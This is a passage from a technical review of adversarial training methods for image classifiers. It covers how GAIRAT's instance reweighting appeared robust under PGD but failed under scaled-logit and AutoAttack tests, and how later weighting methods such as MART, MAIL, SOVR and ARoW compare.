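Zhang and colleagues were not the first to stop the attack early. Pang and colleagues trace the trick to the runner-up in the defence track of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) independently arrived at a similar method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*.

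Their rule stops PGD on an image once the highest wrong-class probability exceeds the true-class probability by more than a limit $\lambda$. With two classes, this caps the loss at about $-\log((1-\lambda)/2)$, though the last step can overshoot. A limit of 0 stops the attack at the decision boundary with a loss of 0.69, and a limit of 0.2 allows a loss of 0.92. The limit rises during training until the attack runs at full strength, whereas friendly training normally keeps $\tau$ small throughout.

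Sitawarin and colleagues tested the 2021 version of this method, P-SAT, with AutoAttack, using the same radius as in training. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Radius | Clean, standard (%) | Clean, P-SAT (%) | AutoAttack, standard (%) | AutoAttack, P-SAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 80.67 | 83.99 | 45.19 | 44.54 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.18 | 86.84 | 49.72 | 50.75 |
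| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 16/255 | 63.66 | 66.99 | 23.78 | 22.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 24/255 | 41.68 | 52.58 | 15.21 | 12.24 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34 | 16/255 | 49.10 | 72.20 | 28.00 | 31.25 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34 | 24/255 | 42.55 | 62.15 | 21.05 | 20.00 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.45 | 11.22 | 97.87 | 11.22 | 58.50 |

On CIFAR-10 with the small network, P-SAT again traded robustness for clean accuracy, losing three points and gaining eleven at 24/255. Sitawarin and colleagues rank methods by the sum of the two accuracies, so they count this as a large gain, though they acknowledge that other measures are possible. On the wide network, P-SAT improved both accuracies by about one point or less. Wang and colleagues' dynamic training scored 45.38% under AutoAttack on that network, more than four points below standard adversarial training.

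The gains were clearest where standard training had barely worked. On MNIST at a radius of 0.45, the standard network gave the same output for every image, and changing the optimizer, learning rate or random seed did not make it train at radii of 0.35 or more. P-SAT and dynamic training both solved this problem, and dynamic training reached 65.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, seven points more than P-SAT. At a radius this large, starting with weak attacks seems to matter more than the rule for stopping them.

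## Weighting examples by how quickly they fall: GAIRAT and the attack that undid its gains

Friendly training weakens the attack on images that are easy to fool. Zhang and much of the same group soon used the same information differently in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT). GAIRAT runs every attack at full strength but multiplies each image's loss by a weight, which is large if PGD fools the network quickly and small if it needs many steps or fails.

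### Why some images should count more

Zhang and colleagues argue for unequal weights because networks run short of capacity during adversarial training. A ResNet-18 can fit every clean CIFAR-10 training image, but in 100 epochs of adversarial training, neither it nor larger networks came close to zero error on the attacked training images, and adding parameters lowered the error only a little. At a radius of 16/255, the ResNet-18 could barely fit even the clean images. They conclude that keeping the prediction constant across a box around each image uses up most of a network's capacity, so training should devote that capacity to the images that matter most.

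They add that the volume a network must smooth grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, as $(1+\varepsilon)^{d}$. But the volume of the box itself is $(2\varepsilon)^{d}$, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about $10^{-3694}$ of the space of all images. Neither number measures how much capacity the task needs. The training errors are better evidence, but too little training could also explain them, since they accept that longer training would bring the errors down too.

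Zhang and colleagues argue that the images near the decision boundary, which they call attackable, matter more than those far from it, which they call guarded. In standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the number of guarded images grew over time and jumped when the learning rate first fell. They argue that the guarded images then dominate the updates and cause the overfitting that lowers robustness late in training.

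Cross-entropy already favours difficult images, because they have a higher loss. GAIRAT justifies a separate weight by arguing that adversarial training teaches the network to prevent high losses, so the size of the loss no longer separates important images from unimportant ones very well. The paper calls this the blocking effect.

### Counting steps and setting weights

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary with a count, $\kappa$. PGD starts from the clean image, and before each of its $K$ steps the algorithm checks the network's prediction. Every correct prediction adds one to $\kappa$. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack usually gets $\kappa=0$, and one that it classifies correctly at every check gets $\kappa=K$. The algorithm doesn't check after the last step, so an image that is first misclassified after step ten of PGD-10 gets the same count as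 one that is never misclassified.

The example weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

For the main experiments on WRN-32-10, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda=0$ and $K=10$, which simplifies the formula to $w=1/(1+e^{-2(5-\kappa)})$. This weight is close to 1 for small $\kappa$ and close to 0 for large $\kappa$, with a sharp drop from 0.88 at $\kappa=4$ to 0.12 at $\kappa=6$. An image with $\kappa=0$ counts about 22,000 times as much as one with $\kappa=10$.

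The group also tried other values of $\lambda$ and two gentler rules, a sigmoid and a straight line. These are the weights for $K=10$:

| Rule | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, λ = 0 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |
| tanh, λ = −1 | 0.9997 | 0.119 | 0.000006 |
| Sigmoid, λ = 0 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| Straight line | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.091 |

The tanh rule gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20 on a ResNet-18. Lowering $\lambda$, which takes even more weight from the guarded images, raised that accuracy further but reduced clean accuracy.

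Before each update, the algorithm divides every weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. The inputs A, B and C from the earlier two-pixel example show the effect, again with a radius of 0.10 and ten steps of 0.02:

| Input | Score | κ | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 2 | 0.998 | 53.1% |
| B | 0.21 | 4 | 0.881 | 46.9% |
| C | 0.57 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% |

Equal weights would give each input a third of the total. Here C has almost no weight, and A and B share nearly all of it. If all three inputs had $\kappa=10$, dividing by the sum would make their weights equal again, as in standard training.

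Early in training, the network performs too poorly for $\kappa$ to be very informative, so GAIRAT begins with a burn-in period in which it weights all images equally. On WRN-32-10 this lasted 60 of the 120 epochs, until the learning rate first fell. With a shorter burn-in, a ResNet-18 was more accurate under PGD-20 and slightly less accurate on clean images.

### The claimed gains

Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-32-10 networks on CIFAR-10 five times per method. They also combined the weights with friendly training and called the result GAIR-FAT. The table gives median accuracies in per cent. PGD+ is again the attack with five random starts.

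| Checkpoint | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Best | GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Best | GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 |
| Last | Standard | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| Last | GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| Last | GAIR-FAT | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points under PGD-20 and 4.33 under PGD+, but lost 1.17 points on clean images. GAIR-FAT beat standard training on all three measures.

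The paper's own results contained warning signs. The best GAIRAT network was 2.20 points less accurate under PGD+ than under PGD-20, a drop about three times as large as the best standard network's. When Zhang and colleagues added the weights to TRADES on a WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 56.43% to 63.32%, but the weighted network's accuracy was 6.55 points lower under PGD+. The PGD-20 results support the claim that GAIRAT reduces overfitting, but the PGD+ results don't. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 4.05 points with GAIRAT and 5.23 with standard training, while under PGD+ it fell by 5.29 and 5.20.

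The clearest sign is in an appendix, where the group reports that the Carlini and Wagner attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to around 40% with both standard training and GAIRAT. They attribute this to a mismatch between that attack and training on PGD, and leave it for future work.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that a tiny change to PGD removed GAIRAT's advantage. Their attack multiplies the network's logits by ten before it computes the cross-entropy. This keeps the logits in the same order, so no prediction changes. The attack also searches the same box of perturbations as before.

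The last GAIRAT checkpoint was 43.89% accurate under this attack, compared with the 53.76% its developers reported under PGD-20. The 43.89% is also lower than the 46.08% they reported for standard training under PGD+. The same multiplication made PGD less effective on the networks from standard and friendly training.

The comparison is somewhat loose because Hitaj and colleagues copied the reported accuracies from the original papers and used Mądry and colleagues' public network as their standard network, rather than training one alongside GAIRAT. They also did not run AutoAttack. Still, a fall of almost ten points is about twenty times the spread between GAIRAT's training runs.

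### Why the scale matters: an illustration with three logits

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the first class is the true one. (The numbers are invented and do not come from a GAIRAT network.) Croce and Hein give a formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy, which can be written as

$$g=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,g_j-(1-p_y)\,g_y,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ is that class's probability and $y$ is the true class. The attack lowers the true logit and raises the wrong ones, each in proportion to its probability. Multiplying the logits by ten changes the probabilities and therefore the proportions:

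| Scale | Probabilities | Runner-up's share of the upward push | Third class's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.441, 0.361, 0.198 | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.881, 0.119, 0.0003 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

At scale 1, more than a third of the attack's upward push on the logits goes to a class that is far from winning. At scale 10, nearly all of it goes to the runner-up, so the attack follows almost the same gradient as it would with the margin loss, which is the runner-up's logit minus the true class's logit.

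The diluted push can move the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a change of size $t$, spread over many pixels, leaves the true logit unchanged, raises the runner-up by $t$ and lowers the third logit by $2t$. The box limits $t$ to between −0.25 and 0.25.

| t | Logits | Prediction | Cross-entropy, scale 1 | Cross-entropy, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.00, 0.55, 0.70 | correct | 0.866 | 0.059 |
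| 0 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.20 | correct | 0.819 | 0.127 |
| 0.25 | 1.00, 1.05, −0.30 | wrong | 0.843 | 0.974 |

Ordinary PGD moves from the clean image towards −0.25, where the loss is highest but the prediction is still correct. The scaled attack moves towards 0.25 and finds the error.

Hitaj and colleagues argue that scaling works because it restores the flow of gradients to the attack, but this is at best a partial explanation. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a larger gradient makes no difference unless entries had rounded to zero. That happens when a network is very confident, and the fix is then to divide the logits, as Croce and Hein did, rather than multiply them. In the illustration, the gradient at scale 1 is large enough to use but points in an unhelpful direction.

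The illustration also suggests why multiplying the logits weakens the attack on other networks. In single-precision arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17. When the logits are multiplied by 10, an original lead of 1.7 is enough, and the attack loses the part of the gradient that lowers the true logit. This happens more often in networks with larger leads.

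Measurements on real networks support the idea that GAIRAT produces small leads. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) plotted the margin loss of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. With standard training, the images formed two groups, one with large leads for the true class and one with leads near zero. With GAIRAT, they formed a single sharp peak near zero. GAIRAT had shrunk the leads of the easy images without enlarging those of the difficult ones.

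This is unsurprising given the weight formula. Once the network defends an image well, the image has almost no weight, so training does little to keep its lead large. The weight rises again only when PGD can fool the network within about five steps.

A small lead isn't a weakness in itself, because dividing every logit by ten would shrink all the leads without changing a decision. What counts is the lead relative to how fast the logits change with the image. If the logit $z_k$ of class $k$ changes by at most $L_k$ per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance, no attack within $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction as long as

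$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)\ >\ \big(\max_k L_k+L_y\big)\,\varepsilon.$$

Kanai and colleagues estimated the $L_k$ from gradients at the images and counted how many images failed this condition. Most methods that favour difficult images, as GAIRAT does, had more failures than standard training. The small leads therefore probably make the network easier to fool and also spread its probabilities so evenly that ordinary PGD underestimates how easily it is fooled. The second effect fits an earlier explanation by Kim and colleagues, who blamed the high entropy (evenly spread probabilities) of GAIRAT's predictions.

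### Why more steps did not reveal the problem

Zhang and colleagues had seen PGD converge within 100 steps, and Hitaj and colleagues found that even 200 steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Both results would be expected if PGD was already close to a maximum of the loss. In the example with the shift $t$, cross-entropy is highest at −0.25, which is the wrong place, so a longer attack only reaches it more reliably.

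Random starts would help little there. The change is spread over many pixels, and random noise on those pixels mostly cancels out, so nearly every run starts close to $t=0$ and moves in the same direction. PGD+ found some adversarial examples that PGD-20 had missed, but it was still maximizing the same loss.

In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks that show how much the loss matters. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the GAIRAT paper. A different Wang led the work on dynamic training. They trained with each method five times, using only CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

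| Test | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, GAIRAT | WRN-32-10, standard | WRN-32-10, GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.86 | 83.22 | 87.80 | 86.30 |
| PGD-100 | 48.91 | 54.81 | 49.43 | 58.74 |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 47.70 | 50.95 | 49.12 | 55.64 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 51.61 | 39.86 | 53.38 | 45.57 |
| AutoAttack | 44.90 | 33.35 | 48.46 | 40.30 |

GAIRAT is more accurate than standard training under both attacks that maximize cross-entropy. A better search with the same loss lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by three or four points, while the Carlini and Wagner attack lowers it by 13 to 15 points from the PGD-100 figure. Against standard training, the Carlini and Wagner attack is the weakest of the four. Its weakness against the standard ResNet-18 contradicts the appendix of the GAIRAT paper, which reported that both methods fell to around 40% accuracy under this attack, although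 the training settings differed.

On the wide network, GAIRAT's accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack is 45.57%, close to the 43.89% that Hitaj and colleagues measured with scaled logits. This is expected, because multiplying the logits brings cross-entropy close to the margin loss that the Carlini and Wagner attack uses.

The same problem affects training, because GAIRAT uses unscaled cross-entropy both to attack each image and to compute $\kappa$. If PGD moves in the wrong direction on an image that a better attack could cause the network to misclassify, the image gets $\kappa=10$ and almost no weight, so training does little to correct the weakness. Wang, Liu and their co-authors criticise $\kappa$ as a measure of distance partly for this reason.

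### The network that passed AutoAttack

One network from the GAIRAT group, a WRN-28-10 called GAIR-RST, did well under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and it reached 89.36% accuracy on clean images and 59.64% under AutoAttack. Hitaj and colleagues contrast their own finding with this result, which they give as about 59%, but they attacked a different network, trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

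The score is weak evidence that the weights help. An earlier network by Carmon and colleagues, with the same architecture and extra images but no example weights, scored only 0.11 points lower, at 59.53%. That difference would be negligible even if both networks had been tested at the same radius. According to the code page for *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, GAIR-RST was tested at 0.031 and Carmon's network at 8/255, which is about 0.0314. GAIR-RST loses 29.72 points between a radius of zero and 0.031. At that average rate, the slightly larger radius would lower its score by another 0.36 points, more than its whole lead. The code page also describes GAIR-RST as the best publicly available network of its architecture, but the table on that page lists another with 60.04% under AutoAttack.

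GAIR-RST also differs from GAIRAT in the two respects that seem to have caused the trouble. Its loss for each image is

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\beta\Big[w\,D(\tilde x_{\text{PGD}})+(1-w)\,D(\tilde x_{\text{CW}})\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how much the prediction on an attacked image differs from the prediction on the clean one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. PGD on cross-entropy produces $\tilde x_{\text{PGD}}$, and the Carlini and Wagner attack produces $\tilde x_{\text{CW}}$. An image with a tiny $w$ therefore doesn't drop out of training. The network trains almost fully on its Carlini and Wagner version, and every image also keeps its clean loss. Most of the guarded images are thus trained against the very attack that exposes GAIRAT.

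### AutoAttack without extra data

In Wang's comparison, GAIRAT trained on CIFAR-10 alone was 11.6 points worse than standard training under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18, and 8.2 points worse on the wide network. Another table in the same paper lists GAIRAT at 36.32% on ResNet-18 instead of 33.35%, which would still leave it 8.6 points behind.

Kanai and colleagues got similar results with their own training runs, three per method, keeping the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10:

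| Dataset and network | Clean, standard (%) | Clean, GAIRAT (%) | AutoAttack, standard (%) | AutoAttack, GAIRAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 48.0 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 51.9 | 41.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 45.6 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 23.7 | 19.8 |

Unlike friendly training, GAIRAT loses robustness without gaining clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both groups found it less accurate than standard training on clean images too.

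GAIRAT's weights reduce robustness less when part of the loss ignores them. In Wang's tests on ResNet-18, adding the weights to TRADES lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.10% to 44.40%, and adding them to MART lowered it from 48.40% to 46.00%. Both methods have a second loss term that still trains the network on guarded images. These results fit the view that GAIRAT reduces robustness by nearly removing those images from training, though the methods also differ in other ways.

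### The authors' reply

The conference version of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* appeared in May 2021, two months after Hitaj and colleagues' report. In the final version, Zhang and colleagues concede that GAIRAT resists PGD well but does not do equally well against every attack, citing other work rather than Hitaj's report. They argue that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect a network from all the others, and they suggest adding more attacks to GAIRAT in future work.

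The reply is fair as a general statement about adversarial training, and GAIR-RST, which adds a second attack, even suggests that the remedy could work. But the reply doesn't explain why GAIRAT does worse than the method it was meant to improve. Standard adversarial training also uses only PGD on cross-entropy, and in Wang's tests it lost 4.0 points on ResNet-18 and 1.0 on the wide network when AutoAttack replaced PGD-100. GAIRAT lost 21.5 and 18.4. Training could also have anticipated the scaled attack, which is PGD with the same loss function in the same box, changed only by a factor of ten.

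## Later ways of weighting examples, and whether they pass stronger tests

GAIRAT may have failed because the number of attack steps is a poor measure of which images matter, or because unequal weights are a bad idea in general. Later work helps to separate these explanations, since some methods replaced the step count with a better measure and others left the main loss unchanged and weighted only an added penalty.

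### MART: weighting a penalty by confidence

Weighting a penalty predates GAIRAT. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, first studied the images that a network misclassifies even without an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, then selected the 13% of training images it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, treating one set differently each time.

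Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training drastically reduced accuracy under PGD-20, while leaving the correctly classified images unattacked hardly changed it. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD-10 made almost no difference. Penalising changes in the prediction under attack clearly helped, and more on the misclassified images than on the others.

This led to MART, whose loss for a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $\hat x$ is

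$$-\log p_y(\hat x)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat x)\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy, and the second penalizes high probability on the most likely wrong class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions on the clean and adversarial images differ, and TRADES uses the same penalty. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty has a weight of 0.5 if the network gives the clean image's true class a probability of 90%, and 3.5 if that probability is 30%. Every image keeps the first two terms in full, so no image drops out of training as it can in GAIRAT.

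On a ResNet-18, Wang and Zou's group reported 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.55% for standard training, and a similar gain under the Carlini and Wagner attack. They found no sign of gradient masking, since PGD-20 was stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, and a gradient-free attack was no stronger than PGD.

Gowal and colleagues found a much smaller gain from MART when they used stronger attacks. On a WRN-28-10, MART reached 51.93% robust accuracy and standard adversarial training reached 50.80%. The gap is about five times the spread between identical runs, but MART's clean accuracy was 4.3 points lower, and TRADES matched its robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. With 500,000 extra images, the gain disappeared (58.25% against 58.41%). They also found the masking that earlier checks had missed, most clearly in the large MART network,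 which lost more than ten points of robust accuracy under attacks stronger than PGD-20.

Other groups, including Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, have since trained MART and standard baselines side by side. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, under AutoAttack or Gowal's comparable suite. The wide networks differ slightly in size.

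| Comparison | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, MART | Wide, standard | Wide, MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | 44.28 | 45.88 | 48.18 | 48.51 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 44.90 | 48.40 | 48.46 | 51.40 |
| Gowal and colleagues | – | – | 50.80 | 51.93 |
| Kanai and colleagues | 48.0 | 46.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | – | – | 53.98 | 51.84 |

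MART beats the weaker baselines but loses to the stronger ones. Overfitting is probably part of the reason. In the original experiments, the penalty helped mainly after epoch 80, when it slowed the late loss of robustness. Keeping the best checkpoint can also avoid much of that loss. Overfitting can't be the whole reason, though, because Gowal's group kept the best checkpoint for both methods and still saw a gain.

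MART does better on some other datasets. In the two comparisons with the strongest baselines, it gained 1.3 and 2.3 points on SVHN and 0.2 and 1.0 points on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy was again lower.

### MAIL: a continuous measure instead of a step count

Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose tests had shown that GAIRAT was weak under AutoAttack, attributed the weakness to its use of the step count. In one of their examples, PGD stopped making progress at about step 14 and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, so GAIRAT would treat the image as safe. An attack with momentum and a line search for the step size followed almost the same path but kept making progress, and fooled the network at step 15. The count is also coarse, because every image that survives PGD-10 gets a count of 10, even if it is close to the boundary.

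Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the probabilistic margin, which is the probability of the true class minus that of the strongest wrong class:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}.$$

They tried computing the margin on both clean and attacked images, and preferred attacked images because the results were slightly better overall. As in GAIRAT, weighting starts only when the learning rate first falls, and the algorithm rescales the weights within each batch.

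Suppose the attacked image gets 30% for the true class and 50% for a wrong one, so the margin is −0.20. When MAIL weights ordinary cross-entropy, it uses $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$, so the weight is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or 0.047. When it weights the penalty in TRADES or MART, it uses $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$, so the weight is 0.599.

| Margin on the attacked image | Weight on cross-entropy | Weight on the penalty |
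|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.953 | 0.832 |
| −0.2 | 0.047 | 0.599 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.000002 | 0.168 |

The cross-entropy weights hardly match the stated aim of favouring images near the boundary. An image exactly on the boundary gets almost no weight, and nearly all the weight goes to images that the attack has pushed far into a wrong class. Over the range in the table, the penalty weights vary by a factor of five and the cross-entropy weights by a factor of about 400,000.

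These are the CIFAR-10 results for each version:

| Network | Method | Clean, without MAIL (%) | Clean, MAIL (%) | AutoAttack, without MAIL (%) | AutoAttack, MAIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.86 | 84.52 | 44.90 | 44.22 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.00 | 81.84 | 48.10 | 50.60 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 82.28 | 84.12 | 48.40 | 47.20 |
| WRN-32-10 | PGD | 87.80 | 84.83 | 48.46 | 47.10 |
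| WRN-32-10 | TRADES | 86.36 | 84.00 | 53.40 | 53.90 |

MAIL's better measure avoided most of the robustness loss seen with GAIRAT. On the ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, GAIRAT scored 11.6 points below standard training, while MAIL scored 0.7 points below it. Under PGD-100, however, the same MAIL network scored 6.3 points above standard training. Kanai's group found larger losses when they trained this version themselves, between 4.4 and 8.6 points across three datasets.

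Only the combination with TRADES improved robustness. On the ResNet-18, the gain was 2.5 points, well beyond the spread between runs, but clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. A stronger TRADES penalty also raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy, so some of this gain may be possible without weighting examples. On the wide network, the gain was only half a point.

Moving the weights from cross-entropy to a penalty is also not enough. GAIRAT's much steeper weights lowered TRADES's result by 3.7 points on the same ResNet-18, and MAIL's gentle weights lowered MART's by 1.2. The steepness of the weights seems to matter too, but GAIRAT and MAIL also measure distance differently, so these results can't isolate its effect.

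*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that an image can be safe under one attack and vulnerable to another. Its method is therefore more cautious, dividing weight only between an image and its own attacked versions and never moving weight from one image to another. It did better than both global weights and equal weights when the test attack differed from the training attack.

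### Why a larger weight buys so little

Kanai and colleagues give a reason to doubt weighted cross-entropy regardless of the measure used. In their toy problem, gradient descent directly updates an image's logits for $K$ classes, starting from zero, with a loss weight $w$. After a long training time $t$, the true class's logit exceeds the others by about $\log(Kwt)$. Because $w$ is inside the logarithm, increasing it adds only a constant to this gap.

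With ten classes and $t=1{,}000$, a weight of 1 gives a lead of about 9.2. Raising the weight to 10 increases the lead only to 11.5, but lowering it to 0.00005, the smallest weight in GAIRAT before rescaling, cuts the lead to about 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative because a real network shares its parameters between images, but they fit the small leads that Kanai's group measured in GAIRAT.

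Their alternative, SOVR, changes the loss for difficult images instead of its weight. In each batch it ranks the attacked images by how far the true class leads. Those with large leads keep cross-entropy. The rest, 40% of the batch for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, get the one-versus-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big).$$

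In the toy problem, this loss gives a lead of about $2\log(wt)$, which is 13.8 in the example. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured lead was 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy.

| Dataset and network | Clean, standard (%) | Clean, SOVR (%) | AutoAttack, standard (%) | AutoAttack, SOVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
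| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 24.3 |

The gains are modest but hold across all four settings, with little or no drop in clean accuracy. Adding SOVR to AWP also raised AutoAttack accuracy by a point. Part of the benefit came from using the new loss only on difficult images, since using it on every image caused more overfitting and did worse. However, the group tuned the share of images and the strength of the new loss for each dataset, which gives SOVR some advantage over a baseline without those settings.

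Weighted cross-entropy isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues' EWAT gives more weight to images with evenly spread predictions. In Kanai's tests, it scored two points higher than standard training on SVHN and within 0.3 points of it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### ARoW: weighting the penalty by the attacked prediction

Yang and colleagues kept the TRADES penalty but changed how much each image contributes to it. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), minimises

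$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(x,y)+2\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(\hat x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class slightly below 100%. The weight comes from a bound on the share of inputs that an attack can make the network misclassify. If the true class keeps at least half the probability under the worst attack, it is still the top class and the image can't add to that share. The bound counts a changed prediction only when the true class's probability falls below one half, and $2(1-p_y(\hat x))$ smoothly replaces that condition.

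MART bases each image's weight on the model's prediction for the clean image, so it can give too little weight to images that are vulnerable to attack. Suppose the model gives the true class 90% on two clean images, and an attack lowers one to 85% and the other to 30%. MART gives both images a weight of 0.1, while ARoW gives the first 0.3 and the second 1.4.

Yang's group trained each method three times, averaging the weights during training on the two CIFAR datasets:

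| Dataset and network | Clean, TRADES (%) | Clean, ARoW (%) | AutoAttack, TRADES (%) | AutoAttack, ARoW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.86 | 87.65 | 54.31 | 55.15 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.23 | 62.38 | 29.07 | 30.42 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 91.62 | 92.79 | 51.06 | 51.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 92.26 | 88.19 | 88.54 |

The SVHN gain is no larger than the standard error of the TRADES result, but the other gains are clearer. Label smoothing accounts for part of the CIFAR-10 gain. ARoW leads by 0.49 points when both methods use smoothing and by 0.70 when neither does. ARoW also stayed ahead on both clean and robust accuracy as the researchers varied $\lambda$, so its lead doesn't come only from striking a different balance between the two.

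Masking doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD, MART and ARoW scored almost the same on CIFAR-10, 56.30% and 56.37%. With the loss that rescaling can't affect, MART fell to 51.87%, while ARoW fell only to 55.17%.

The weights also helped the less robust images, as intended. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by how robustly a PGD-trained network classified them. Under PGD-10, the ARoW network classified 161 more images correctly than the TRADES network in the three less robust groups, and five more in the most robust group. Unlike GAIRAT, ARoW did not lose robustness on the easy images, which keep their full clean loss.

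It is less certain how much the exact weight matters. Yang's group also tried a penalty that grows with confidence on the clean image, the reverse of MART's rule. It clearly beat MART and came close to ARoW. They take this as evidence against MART's weight, but if opposite weightings can both work, the rest of the loss may matter more.

With 500,000 extra images, ARoW scored 60.91% on a WRN-28-10. HAT, a TRADES variant that adds specially constructed helper images, scored 60.96% without weighting examples. ARoW is simpler to run because HAT needs a second network, trained in the ordinary way, but weighting examples added little when the extra data was used.

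### Whether difficult images deserve more weight

Papers on weighting still do not all use stronger tests. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) learns the weights by optimizing for the worst-case weighting, but its headline gain of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 is against PGD, an attack that GAIRAT also withstood. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that earlier weighting methods fail against stronger attacks, while weights based on each clean image's vulnerability do not.

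Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, question the premise. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, and tracked the 10,000 hardest. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy on the attacked versions of these images began to rise, and robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest images barely changed. They conclude that the network was memorising the labels of hard images, and report that removing them from training made the network more robust.

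This appears to contradict MART's first experiment, in which misclassified images were the ones that mattered, but the two experiments treated those images differently. Wang and Zou's group left them in training without an attack, which teaches the network to fit them in a way that need not be robust, while Lee's group removed them altogether. The penalty in MART and ARoW also penalises differences between predictions before and after the attack, without using the label. A larger weight on it therefore doesn't directly push the network to memorise a label that may be wrong or unrepresentative, whereas a larger weight on cross-entropy does.

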